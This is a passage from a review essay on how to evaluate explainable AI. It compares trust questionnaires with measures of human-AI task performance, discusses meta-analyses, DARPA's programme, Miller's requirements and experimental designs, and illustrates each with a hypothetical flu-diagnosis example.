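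Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference in performance between human-AI combinations with explanations and those without, and they advise researchers to give explanations less attention. Their evidence is indirect because they mostly compared experiments that used explanations with separate experiments that did not, and these also differed in their tasks, people and AI systems.

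*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) analysed 27 articles on tasks where people choose between fixed options. Explanations improved performance by 0.09 compared with the AI's predictions alone, with a confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.16 that just excludes zero. But the benefit was larger in experiments with a higher risk of bias, for instance because their reports did not make clear how participants were assigned to groups. It was 0.05 in the experiments with the lowest risk and 0.28 in those with the highest. Without the highest-risk experiments, the average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant.

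Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier work for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. Humans working with AI again performed better than humans alone, but worse than whichever of the two performed better alone.

| Review | Material | AI help against humans alone | Added effect of explanations | Combination against the better of human and AI |
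|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 articles | 0.59 (AI with explanations) | 0.07, not significant | Not measured |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024 | 106 experiments | 0.64 | No significant difference | −0.23 |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 articles | 0.52 (AI with explanations) | 0.09, or 0.07 without the most doubtful experiments | Not measured |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, 2026 | 420 papers | 0.53 | Larger gains over humans alone where the AI explained | −0.35 |

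Vaccaro and colleagues call the part of the 2026 analysis behind the last row exploratory and warn that experiments with explanations may differ from the rest in other ways, so the row may not contradict the others. They also report the link with explanations only for the gain over humans alone, which can grow because people follow a stronger AI more often. Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9 per cent, came with a measure of the AI alone, so most experimenters in this field omit one of Davis and colleagues' four conditions. The automated method adds uncertainty because the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage.

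### Why the average benefit is small

An average near zero could mean that explanations contain little useful information or that people fail to use it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proposes separating these possibilities by calculating the best performance anyone could achieve with the explanation, how far people fall short of that without it, and how much they actually improve when they receive it. If the flu software's explanations could raise a doctor's accuracy from 80 to 95 per cent but she reaches only 81, the designer should work on presentation or training. If 81 is the most anyone could reach, the explanations contain almost no useful information for her.

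*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help people make decisions only when they let them verify the AI's answer, and that most tasks do not allow easy verification. For example, if diagnostic software lists the symptoms that counted towards flu, a doctor can see what influenced its answer but cannot confirm from the list that the patient has flu.

Some of the positive results fit this account. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), people inspecting images of electronic products for defects did better with explanations than with an AI that gave none, and were no slower. When an explanation draws an inspector's attention to part of an image, she can look for the defect herself.

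The accuracy of explanations also affects performance. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) reports an experiment on recognising activities in videos, in which an AI's answers alone did not significantly improve people's performance. Adding accurate explanations made people faster and reduced their errors, but inaccurate explanations were worse than none. A researcher who averaged the results for both kinds of explanation could conclude that explanations make no difference.

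### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now write the kind of argument that Bansal and colleagues had to take from a book. Fluent text could help people follow the reasoning behind a recommendation, or it could just be more persuasive.

Most of the recent experiments suggest that explanations persuade people to accept the AI's output. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations of varying persuasiveness did not make decisions more accurate on average. People relied more on the AI's predictions, but their reliance on wrong predictions grew at least as much as their reliance on right ones. Persuasive explanations also slowed decisions. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) reports a similar pattern in decisions about tutoring. Written reasoning made people accept more correct suggestions but reject fewer incorrect ones. The explanations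 helped modestly, but in most conditions the teams were still less accurate than the AI alone, which was right 80 per cent of the time.

There is some evidence that people use these explanations critically. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) assessed claims with the help of an AI. They reported using its explanations in 55.5 per cent of the cases where it was right and 48.1 per cent of those where it was wrong. This difference is small and relies on self-reports. Some participants also described catching errors by comparing the explanation with the evidence.

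Letting people ask questions has not yet produced a clear improvement. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) compared two kinds of help, a conversational language model and a fixed set of questions and answers. Average scores for understanding the model being explained were 0.50 and 0.47, not a significant difference. The paper's prediction that a much larger experiment would find about the same is too confident, because the reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 0.12 either way.

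### Better results without better understanding

These findings suggest the main objection to judging explanations by performance, that people may do better only because they defer to a stronger model. Suppose a doctor is right for 70 patients in 100 and the software is right for 90. If an explanation persuades her to accept every answer, she will be right for 20 more patients without learning when the software fails. If the software is later used on a new kind of patient and is right for only 60 in 100, she will do worse than she would have alone.

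The warning about metric hacking therefore applies to performance as well as trust. When the AI is much more accurate than its users, a designer who maximises the users' accuracy will end up with the most persuasive explanation.

The machine-only condition helps researchers detect deference. If the doctor's score rises to 90 and the software alone also scores 90, the doctor is probably deferring to it. Researchers can learn more by separating cases in which the AI was right from those in which it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) did this for questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers made them much more accurate when its suggestion was right but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy when it was wrong. They adopted 77 per cent of the right suggestions and 61 per cent of the wrong ones. An explanation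 that worked only through deference would produce the same pattern, although two candidate answers are not themselves an explanation.

Another test is whether people perform better on their own after using the AI. In *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?* (2024), people did a task alone, then with an AI, then alone again. Their accuracy rose with the AI's help, but afterwards it was no better than at the start. Explanations helped no more than predictions did. The participants apparently learned little about the task, though they may have learned something about the AI's weaknesses, which this design could not detect.

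Deference to the software is sometimes acceptable, because patients benefit from correct diagnoses whether or not their doctor understands how the software works. The objection to deference is strongest when the doctor's job is to catch the software's errors, because a doctor who defers to it cannot catch them.

### People who perform no task

A rejected loan applicant may want an explanation, but she is not working with the model, so there is no joint performance to measure. Davis and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by proposing tests for people like her, whom they call "imposed users". In one test, participants see a decision and identify what would need to change for a better outcome. In another, they work out whether a wrong decision came from incorrect data, biased data or faulty inference. An explanation showing that the bank had recorded the applicant's income incorrectly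 would help participants with the second test.

The objection therefore shows that team performance cannot test every explanation, but it does not rule out judging explanations by their usefulness. That approach still has two problems. A participant playing a loan applicant has not lost a loan, so she may read the explanation more calmly than a real applicant would. Some people may also be entitled to a reason they cannot act on. If a bank refuses an applicant because of debts she cannot repay, it may owe her an explanation even if the explanation improves no outcome, and a performance test would give that explanation no value.

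### Whether people will use the system

In experiments, researchers give participants the AI and often pay them to do the task, but a hospital's doctors may never open the software. Suppose one explanation improves the accuracy of doctors who use it by four points, but only 30 per cent of doctors do, while another improves it by two points and 80 per cent use it. The first would do better in a laboratory test, but the second brings a larger average gain across all the doctors, 1.6 points compared with 1.2.

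The best argument for keeping trust as a criterion is that people may avoid a system they do not trust. But that does not make trust a good measure of adoption. Doctors may trust a piece of software and still avoid it because it is slow, and a hospital can directly count how many of them use it. Measuring trust is still useful for finding out why the others don't use it.

Joint performance does capture refusal when people ignore the AI. Among the participants whose descriptions Bansal and colleagues analysed, 22 per cent said they had mostly done this. Their answers still counted towards the team's accuracy, so an explanation that everyone ignored could not have scored well.

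### Results that do not carry over

The same trust questionnaire can be used for any system, whereas a performance result applies to a particular task. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested different kinds of help with two types of problem, and a designer who had tested only one type would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. For LSAT questions, explanations written by a language model led to the best performance. For visual puzzles, most of the gain came from the AI's prediction, and the kinds of additional information did not differ significantly.

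Even experiments with the same type of task can give different results. Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, and their explanations did no better than a confidence score. The two experiments used different models, explanations and people, so it is unclear why their results differ.

Haag found no significant difference between explanations that show which features mattered, those that give similar examples and those that describe what would change the answer. He suggests that the type of explanation matters less than how well it fits the task. The participants matter too. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowd workers gained less from AI than other people did, which is a problem because the field tests so many explanations on crowd workers.

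This objection limits how far anyone can generalise, but it is not a reason to prefer trust, because trust ratings also failed to carry over from the simplified food task to the real one. To find out whether an explanation will help its doctors, a hospital needs to test it with similar doctors and patients, whichever measure it chooses.

### Whether trust follows from usefulness

Davis and colleagues respond to the worry about adoption by arguing that users will come to trust a system through experience if it is reliable and benefits them, so designers can concentrate on usefulness. They would measure trust only in long studies of a whole system in real use. But they depart from this rule when they include trust questionnaires among the possible measures for a simulated driving task.

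Their answer holds only if people can tell whether a system is useful. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' experiment could tell because they learned after each answer whether it was right. One stopped taking the AI's advice after it led to two mistakes. Another made several mistakes alone and then began following the advice every time. Doctors often lack such feedback. A doctor who sends a patient home on the software's advice may never hear that the patient went to another hospital the next day.

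Trust must also depend more on usefulness than on other influences. In the skin cancer experiment by Ventura and colleagues, however, the AI's performance on the cases people saw had almost no effect on their later trust in the whole system. But participants saw only 15 predictions, and performance might affect trust more over months of use.

A convincing test would follow doctors for months. Hospitals could randomly assign departments to versions of the flu software that look alike but differ in how much they help, then repeatedly record how often doctors diagnose correctly, how much they use the software and how much they trust it. If Davis and colleagues are right, trust should grow faster where the software helps more. Researchers would need to keep questioning doctors who stopped using it, since those who remained would tend to be the ones who liked it. They could also record trust before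 and after an update that changed the software's accuracy, to see whether trust rose or fell with accuracy.

To test the warning about inflated trust, researchers would give some departments explanations designed to make the software seem trustworthy. Doctors there should start out trusting the software more than doctors in other departments do. If the warning is correct, their trust would stay higher than the software's performance justifies. If it soon fell to the level in other departments, experience would have corrected it, and designing for trust would be less dangerous than Davis and colleagues fear. Most of the 82 medical studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed tested a prototype only once, so they could not have shown whether trust stayed too high or fell with experience.

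## Measuring attitude and outcome together

Davis and colleagues would measure trust only in long studies of systems in real use. Other researchers prefer to measure attitudes and outcomes in the same study, because each helps to interpret the other. If a hospital's doctors diagnose no better with explanations, a questionnaire may show that they found the explanations confusing. Even when the doctors like the explanations very much, the hospital has to count correct diagnoses to know whether the explanations help.

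### Six measures in a chain

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues proposed six measures for evaluating a system that explains itself. They revised the set in *Measures for explainable AI* (2023), which contains Hoffman's trust scale.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it |
|---|---|
| Explanation goodness | Researchers who did not build the system answer yes-or-no questions about the explanation, such as whether it is detailed enough |
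| Explanation satisfaction | Users rate seven statements after working with the system, for example that the explanation tells them how to use it |
| Mental model | Users show how they think the system works, for example by predicting its outputs or drawing a diagram |
| Curiosity | Users who ask for an explanation tick their reasons, such as surprise at what the AI did |
| Trust | Users fill in the eight-item trust scale |
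| Performance | Researchers record success and speed on the task, and how well users predict the AI |

The goodness of an explanation and users' satisfaction with it cover nearly the same qualities, but independent researchers judge goodness without using the system for the task, while users rate their satisfaction after working with it. An explanation can therefore pass the researchers' checklist and still fail to satisfy a doctor who needed different information. Users may also feel satisfied when their understanding is flawed, which is one reason to examine their mental models separately. Researchers can do this by breaking an expert's account of the system into concepts and relations, then counting how many appear in the user's account.

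Hoffman and colleagues link the measures by proposing that good, satisfying explanations should help users form an accurate mental model, which should lead to appropriate trust and good performance. Curiosity matters because it makes people look for explanations, but an overly detailed explanation can suppress it.

The chain can help a designer find where an explanation fails. Suppose doctors are satisfied with the flu software's explanations but cannot predict when it will be wrong. The explanations have not given them an accurate mental model, so the designer needs to change what the explanations contain. If the doctors can predict the errors but still accept wrong diagnoses, the cause is more likely something else, such as lack of time.

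Evidence for the chain is limited. In 2018, Hoffman and colleagues proposed as a primary hypothesis that good performance is a sign of a good mental model. But they cited an experiment by Berry and Broadbent in which people could control a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. *Measures for explainable AI* treats the link as an assumption that still needs testing, and calls the chain "deficient" as a psychological model. People often return to an explanation several times, and their trust does not settle at one value. A cautious user might come to trust a system, lose that trust after it makes a mistake no human would make, and regain some after another explanation.

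*Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that people's ratings on its explainability questionnaire correlated with their trust and their performance, which offers some support for a connection between the measures. The correlation cannot show that better explanations increased trust or improved performance, since people who do well at a task may rate the explanations more generously.

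Hoffman and colleagues also did little testing of the satisfaction scale. In 2018, eight volunteers used it to rate good and deliberately bad explanations of things such as cruise control. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large difference that was not quite statistically significant (p < 0.08). The chain is therefore more useful as a list of what to measure than as an established account of how explanations work.

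### How DARPA used the model

Hoffman's team supplied the psychological model for DARPA's programme and worked on an evaluation framework with the Naval Research Laboratory, the programme's independent evaluator. According to Gunning and Aha, eleven teams of developers were to use this framework for their own experiments. DARPA left curiosity out of its list of measures and added correctability as "extra credit", which covers whether users can identify and correct the system's errors.

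The plan also included a control condition, in which people used a state-of-the-art system that could not produce explanations. Suppose doctors diagnose 80 of 100 patients correctly with the best unexplainable software, 77 with an explainable system whose explanations are switched off, and 81 when they are switched on. The explanations add four correct diagnoses, but the hospital gains only one by choosing the explainable system. Without the control condition, researchers would not see how much accuracy the developers gave up to make the model explainable. None of the planned conditions had people do the task without any AI.

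Gunning and colleagues' 2021 retrospective reviewed the programme's successes, failures and lessons. The programme's user studies had 12,700 participants, 1,900 of them supervised, according to slides from July 2021 published by the National Academies. Users preferred AI that explained its decisions to AI that only stated them, but explanations improved performance only when the task was difficult enough. A researcher who asked only about preferences would therefore recommend explanations even for tasks too easy to benefit from them.

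In the programme's work on self-driving cars, safety and trust both improved when users could give the system advice as written rules, and trust rose more than it did with explanations alone. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who worked on one of the programme's projects, concluded that explanations need to be closely tailored to the situation.

### Miller's four requirements

DARPA's conditions varied the explanations, but researchers also need to know whether users ought to trust the model. Miller objects that most studies count a rise in reported trust as a success without knowing this. He sets four requirements:

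- Task performance: participants do a task with results that researchers can measure.
- Risk: participants stand to lose something if they trust a bad system or distrust a good one, and they know it.
- Reliance: participants can choose whether to rely on the machine.
- Manipulated trustworthiness: researchers vary how good the machine is and measure trust at each level.

Any study of trust needs a measurable task and a risk. Participants need a choice about whether to rely on the system only when the study measures demonstrated trust. To test how an explanation affects trust, researchers need to vary the system's trustworthiness, even if they measure trust only with a questionnaire. Jacovi and colleagues proposed changing a system to see whether trust changes with it. Miller's requirement extends this idea to explanations, so that researchers can see whether an explanation makes trust follow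 the system's quality more closely.

Risk is the hardest of these to create in a laboratory. The simplest method is to pay a bonus for good results. Miller cites research by Amir and colleagues, which found that small bonuses affect people's decisions in economic games, even online. A participant who plays a loan applicant performs no task, but she has something to lose if her bonus depends on another participant's decision. Points in a game can also work. In one of Miller's experiments, some participants made a leaderboard, and people then asked if they could take part again without pay. Researchers can also deceive participants into thinking they are at risk, but this raises ethical concerns.

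Miller argues that losing a bonus is a real but small risk, and warns against applying the results to high-stakes decisions. A doctor might rely on the flu software when only a few cents are at risk, but not when a patient's health is.

### Three experimental protocols

Miller relates three protocols from earlier experiments to the trust fall, in which a person falls backwards and relies on others to catch them. In the machine version, people get to know a system and then choose whether it should act for them.

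Huber and colleagues (2021) introduced each participant to AI agents that differed in quality, along with explanations of how the agents behaved. Participants then chose an agent for each of a series of tasks before seeing any output or explanation for that task. If one kind of explanation helps people judge quality better than another, people who received it should choose the better agent more often. Researchers need to vary the order in which participants encounter the agents, because the first may affect how people judge the second.

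In another protocol, each participant sees only one agent and chooses whether to rely on it or do the task herself. In a variation by Hussein and colleagues (2020), each participant worked with both a better and a worse agent, in varying order, and filled in a trust questionnaire at intervals. They made an agent worse by adding random errors to its answers.

Recording both trust and choices allows researchers to estimate how much of the effect of quality on reliance passes through reported trust, a method called mediation analysis. In its simplest form:

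total effect on reliance = (effect of quality on trust × effect of trust on reliance) + remaining effect

Suppose the share of patients that doctors hand to the flu software is 30 percentage points higher with a good version than with a bad one. Doctors also rate their trust in the good version one point higher, and among doctors using the same version, each extra point of trust goes with a share 10 percentage points higher. Reported trust then accounts for 10 of the 30 percentage points, and the other 20 reflect influences that the questionnaire missed. This calculation assumes that nothing else affects both trust and reliance, which is risky because researchers can randomly assign the software version but not the doctors' trust.

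Schmidt and Biessmann (2019) varied quality within a single system by selecting cases it got right and cases it got wrong. They measured how much information a person's answers share with the system's answers and with the right ones. The information shared by two sets of answers is

I(Yₕ, Yₐ) = Σ p(yₕ, yₐ) log [ p(yₕ, yₐ) / (p(yₕ) p(yₐ)) ]

where Yₕ are the person's answers, Yₐ the system's, and p is how often each answer or combination occurs. Their trust score is

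T = I(person's answers, system's answers) / I(person's answers, right answers)

They divide both quantities by the time the person took, but the time cancels out. A score above 1 is meant to indicate too much trust, and a score below 1 too little.

Suppose half the patients have flu, and the software is right about 80 per cent of those with flu and 80 per cent of those without. A doctor who copies every answer scores 3.6. One who is also right 80 per cent of the time, but makes her errors independently of the software, scores 0.34. A doctor who always gives the opposite of the software's answer also scores 3.6, because the software's answer can always be inferred from hers, so the formula can classify complete distrust as extreme trust.

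Miller's objection is that the score measures agreement rather than reliance. He suggests hiding the system's answer and explanation and asking participants to choose whether to rely on the system or on themselves.

### A complete study

A study of the flu software could combine these ideas. Researchers prepare a good version, which is right about 90 patients in 100, and a degraded one, which is right about 60. Doctors working alone are right about 75. The researchers randomly assign each doctor to one version and to one of three displays: answers only, answers with explanation A, or answers with explanation B. The study then has four stages:

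1. The doctor sees 30 patients' records with the software's answers and any explanations. Nobody tells her which answers are right, so she has to judge the software by what she knows and sees.
2. She fills in a trust scale about using this software for patients like these.
3. She sees the records of 30 new patients. For each, she either makes the diagnosis herself or hands the patient to the software, before seeing its answer or an explanation. She earns a bonus for every correct diagnosis, whoever makes it.
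4. She fills in the trust scale again and explains her choices in a short interview.

Because the answers are hidden in the third stage, the doctor can't agree with the software by coincidence. The table below shows invented results, based on the assumption that doctors choose which patients to hand over without regard to whether they or the software would be right.

| Display | Version | Average trust (1 to 5) | Patients handed over | Correct diagnoses |
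|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Good | 3.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Answers only | Degraded | 3.3 | 60% | 66% |
| Explanation A | Good | 3.8 | 80% | 87% |
| Explanation A | Degraded | 2.6 | 20% | 72% |
| Explanation B | Good | 3.9 | 80% | 87% |
| Explanation B | Degraded | 3.8 | 80% | 63% |

The results with the degraded version favor explanation A over explanation B. With A, doctors trust the software less and do more of the work themselves, while with B they trust it more and make more errors than they would with no explanation. If the researchers had tested only the good version, they would have preferred B, which produces slightly more trust there and the same number of correct diagnoses.

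The rise from 3.3 to 3.8 in trust in the degraded version counts against explanation B because the version's performance does not justify it. The cause, perhaps an attractive layout, could also explain the increase for the good version, so even that increase may be unwarranted. The useful figure is the difference in trust between the good and degraded versions, which is 0.1 without explanations, 1.2 with explanation A and still 0.1 with explanation B.

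A rise in trust for a degraded model can be justified. If doctors had expected the software to be right only half the time, they would have reason to trust it more after learning that it was right 60 per cent of the time. Miller requires trust to fall only when the model is worse than people initially believed. Researchers should therefore ask doctors, before they use the software, how accurate they expect it to be.

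Researchers can easily degrade a model by adding random errors, but an explanation of the model's reasoning may not reveal them, because they have nothing to do with that reasoning. A fairer test would use a fault that an explanation could expose, such as reliance on the patient's identification number.

The choice in the third stage also differs from normal medical work, where a doctor sees the software's answer before she decides. The choice shows whether she has learned how good the software is in general, but not whether an explanation helps her notice a particular error. To test that, researchers would have to add a stage in which she sees the software's answers and explanations before making the final diagnosis.

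### Reading the joint results

Reported trust can rise or fall, and the outcome can improve or worsen. The meaning of each combination depends on whether the model is good.

| Effect of the explanation | With the good model | With the degraded model |
|---|---|---|
| Trust up, outcome better | The result designers want, provided that trust does not also rise without reason for the degraded model | Doctors do better despite misplaced trust, perhaps because the explanation taught them something about the illness |
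| Trust up, outcome worse | Doctors like the explanation but rely on the software for the wrong patients | The explanation is persuasive and harmful |
| Trust down, outcome better | Doctors learn where the software fails, but some may stop using it | The explanation exposes the fault, as it did for the wolf classifier |
| Trust down, outcome worse | The explanation drives doctors away from useful software | Doctors keep the patients whom the software would have diagnosed correctly, or the explanation distracts them |

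These interpretations are hypotheses about causes, and researchers can check some of them with the other measures. For example, if trust falls and outcomes improve with the good model, the reason may be that doctors have learned where the software fails. In that case, they should be able to predict its errors. If they can't, the improvement probably has another cause.

### Reusable designs from the Dagstuhl seminar

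In spring 2025, twenty researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to develop experiment designs that others could reuse. Stumpf, Teso and Daly summarise the results in *Explainability in Focus*. The researchers met partly because of confusion over terms. Timo Speith told the participants that he had found nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explainable AI in 160 publications.

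The group started from the criteria of Liao and colleagues and noted that these omitted trust, reliance and the joint performance of people and AI. It then paired subjective measures with objective ones, such as self-reported understanding with observed understanding, so that researchers can detect users who overestimate their understanding of a system. It also separated self-reported trust from observed reliance. Before any user study, researchers should check that the explanations are accurate and stable.

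Self-reported trust and observed reliance are not always easy to tell apart. Stumpf and colleagues class bets on whether the AI will be right as self-reported trust when participants have no personal stake, but they class investment games, in which participants bet points on the AI, as observed reliance. Participants do much the same thing in both, so researchers who use bets need to specify what a participant can lose.

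In one of the designs, nurses decide which patient gets the only free bed in an intensive care unit. Each nurse first chooses alone, then sees the AI's ranking of the patients by urgency and chooses again. One group sees only the ranking, while two others also see different kinds of explanation. The AI is right in 80 per cent of cases. Researchers record whether the nurse picks the right patient and how far she moves towards the AI's advice, and they report performance separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Afterwards, the nurses rate their trust, understanding, satisfaction and workload.

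This design would show whether an explanation persuades nurses to accept wrong advice. But it includes only one version of the AI, and the nurses rate their trust only once, at the end. If one explanation produced higher trust ratings, researchers could not tell whether those ratings would fall with a worse AI. Adding a degraded version, as Miller requires, would solve this. The seminar's reason for not making the AI much worse is that frequent errors might unrealistically turn participants against it.

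The group also recommends different measures for different purposes, in line with the ratings Liao and colleagues collected. For developers who want to improve a model, the main measures are performance and the quality of the explanations, while user satisfaction matters less. Changes in trust are secondary but worth recording, because experts may trust a model less after seeing its errors and more after helping to correct them. For auditors, the group recommends measuring actual understanding, fidelity, stability and how many cases the explanations cover, and considers joint performance and reliance irrelevant.

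Its list for auditors also includes self-reported trust, on the grounds that an auditor should believe she trusts the system. This is a poor criterion for an audit, because a successful explanation can give the auditor good reason to trust the system less, for example by revealing that hiring software discriminates against women.

### How often researchers use both kinds

In the reviews already described, combining self-report with behavioural measures seems common only in some parts of the field. In the review by Visser and colleagues, 27 per cent of the papers that used self-report also observed behaviour, while 48 per cent of those that observed behaviour also used self-report. Nearly all the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used both, but the review included only experiments that measured reliance objectively. Researchers therefore seem more likely to add a questionnaire to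 a behavioural study than to add behavioural observation to a questionnaire study, probably because a questionnaire is easier to add.

### When the measures conflict

Researchers who combine measures still have to decide what to do when the measures disagree. Suppose an explanation leads to two more correct diagnoses per 100 patients but lowers average trust by half a point. Neither measure determines how many points of trust a correct diagnosis is worth.

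One solution is to judge the explanation by its outcome, including how many doctors use the software, and to use trust ratings only to understand why it succeeded or failed. This resolves much of the conflict, but doctors' attitudes may still matter for their own sake. Miller would not want an explanation that made people rely more on a system they felt they could not trust, and Hoffman and colleagues point out that a system that makes work more efficient may not make workers content.

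Using more measures also makes a favourable result by chance more likely. If an explanation has no effect on six independent measures, and researchers test each at the usual 5 per cent level, the probability of at least one significant result is about 26 per cent. Researchers can reduce this problem by stating in advance which measure will decide whether the explanation succeeded.

Attitude and outcome measures can also require different experiments. For a study in which medical experts correct a model's classifications of tumours, the Dagstuhl group recommends 20 images with only three mistakes, because more mistakes could quickly lower trust and affect the other measures. But three mistakes are too few to show much about how well each expert detects errors. Researchers can compensate by recruiting more experts, if enough are available.

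### Cost and duration

*A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021) examines such measures in light of the European Union's proposed AI Act and warns that those involving human participants can be very expensive and hard to reproduce. Miller's requirements add to the cost. To test whether an explanation widens the difference in trust between a good and a degraded model, researchers need four groups instead of two. To match the precision of a two-group comparison, they also need twice as many people in each group, or four times as many in total.

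Studying mental models is slow because researchers have to analyse what people say or draw. Hoffman and colleagues suggest doing this with only 10 to 12 participants. If those with better mental models also perform better, later studies could measure performance alone. However, such a small sample can give only a rough idea of whether the two are related.

Hoffman and colleagues also recommend measuring trust repeatedly, for example after individual explanations, halfway through a study and at the end. This could show whether trust moves towards an appropriate level, but *Measures for explainable AI* acknowledges that too many questions burden participants. The paper reports findings that suggest people need fewer than ten cases to develop a reasonable mental model and begin to trust an AI. Short studies may therefore show how trust begins, but not whether it lasts over months of use.

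Miller also calls for longer studies, but these are hard to reconcile with his requirement to manipulate trustworthiness. A hospital cannot give its doctors deliberately degraded software for months. Miller accepts that his methods do not work where researchers cannot vary a system's quality. Existing variation might be a partial substitute, for example if the software is known to perform worse for some groups of patients. Doctors should then trust it less for those patients, and a good explanation should increase that difference in trust. Such comparisons are weaker than an experiment because the groups also differ in other ways.

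### What counts as good enough

Combining measures does not supply the missing thresholds, which Hoffman and colleagues call metrics. They argue that the right threshold depends on the setting, and that metrics "come from policy" rather than from the definition of a measure. For example, a surgeon who succeeds in less than 90 per cent of operations for carpal tunnel syndrome, a common wrist condition, might be in trouble, whereas a spinal surgeon with a 90 per cent success rate would seem a miracle worker.

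A hospital that followed all of this advice would therefore still have to decide how much improvement justifies the cost of an explanation. It would also have to consider which errors remain. *Measures for explainable AI* raises the possibility that when a system is right 95 per cent of the time, its rare errors are the more harmful ones. A threshold based only on the number of correct diagnoses would not account for how harmful the errors are.
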